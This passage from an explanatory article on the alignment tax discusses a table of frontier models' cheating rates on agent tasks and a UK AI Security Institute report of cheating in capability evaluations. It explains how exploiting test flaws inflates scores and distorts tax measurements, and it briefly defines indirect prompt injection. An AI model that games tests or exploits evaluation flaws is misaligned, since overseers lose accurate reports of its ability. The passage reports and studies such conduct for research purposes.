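| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The least dishonest models are also among the most capable, as AE Studio's argument would lead us to expect. But cheating rates vary widely among strong models. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen more than twenty times as often. Models also rank differently on different kinds of safety. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The confidence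 interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little. There is also reason to be careful with the figure for Fable 5.2, given peralice's experiment.

Even a perfect correlation between capability and honesty wouldn't reveal the tax of any training method. Suppose a method reduces cheating from 40% to 5% of runs and lowers every model's capability score by 2 points, and only the richest developer uses it, so its model scores 78 instead of 80. A poorer rival's model scores 60 and cheats in 40% of runs. The safer model is 18 points ahead, although the method has a tax of 2 points. To measure the tax, a researcher has to apply the method to one copy of a model and compare it with an untreated copy. Ren and colleagues note that holding the model constant has been a weak norm in safety research, because follow-up work easily ignores it.

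Cheating can distort even that comparison. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. If a model passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, its score overstates its ability. Suppose a model scores 60 before alignment training, including 8 points from cheating, and 55 afterwards without cheating. The measured tax is 5 points, but the model's score without cheating has risen from 52 to 55, so the real tax is −3 points. Some alignment taxes on agent benchmarks may therefore be smaller than measured, or even negative.

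### Easier adoption and faster capabilities

If AE Studio is right, developers would adopt the best alignment methods without any law or agreement requiring it, and even a company that rejects safety research would want to use them. AE Studio argues that the realistic alternative is a world in which everyone advances capabilities anyway, without a corresponding guarantee of safety.

The critic who gave the spambot example drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that RLHF makes AI more valuable and so encourages companies to build more of it. This makes the situation worse as long as nobody has solved the alignment problem. On this view, a negative tax leaves alignment researchers less of the time they need.

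The disagreement depends partly on how much of the extra capability would have arrived anyway. If a rival method would have produced the same gain a month later, an alignment method that produces it now brings it forward by a month but may also improve safety in a lasting way. If there is no rival method, the gain could arrive much earlier than it otherwise would have. It also matters whether developers use the method to make their systems safer or use nearly all of its benefit to make them more capable.

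Ren and colleagues would direct safety research towards problems that scaling alone won't solve, and leave the rest to capabilities researchers. Their approach allows for methods with a negative tax, provided they address such problems. A technique that made agents more honest about their work could qualify, because users would spend less time checking it. Removing hazardous knowledge is much less promising, because the knowledge is itself a capability. A model that knows less about dangerous viruses will also be less useful to a virologist.
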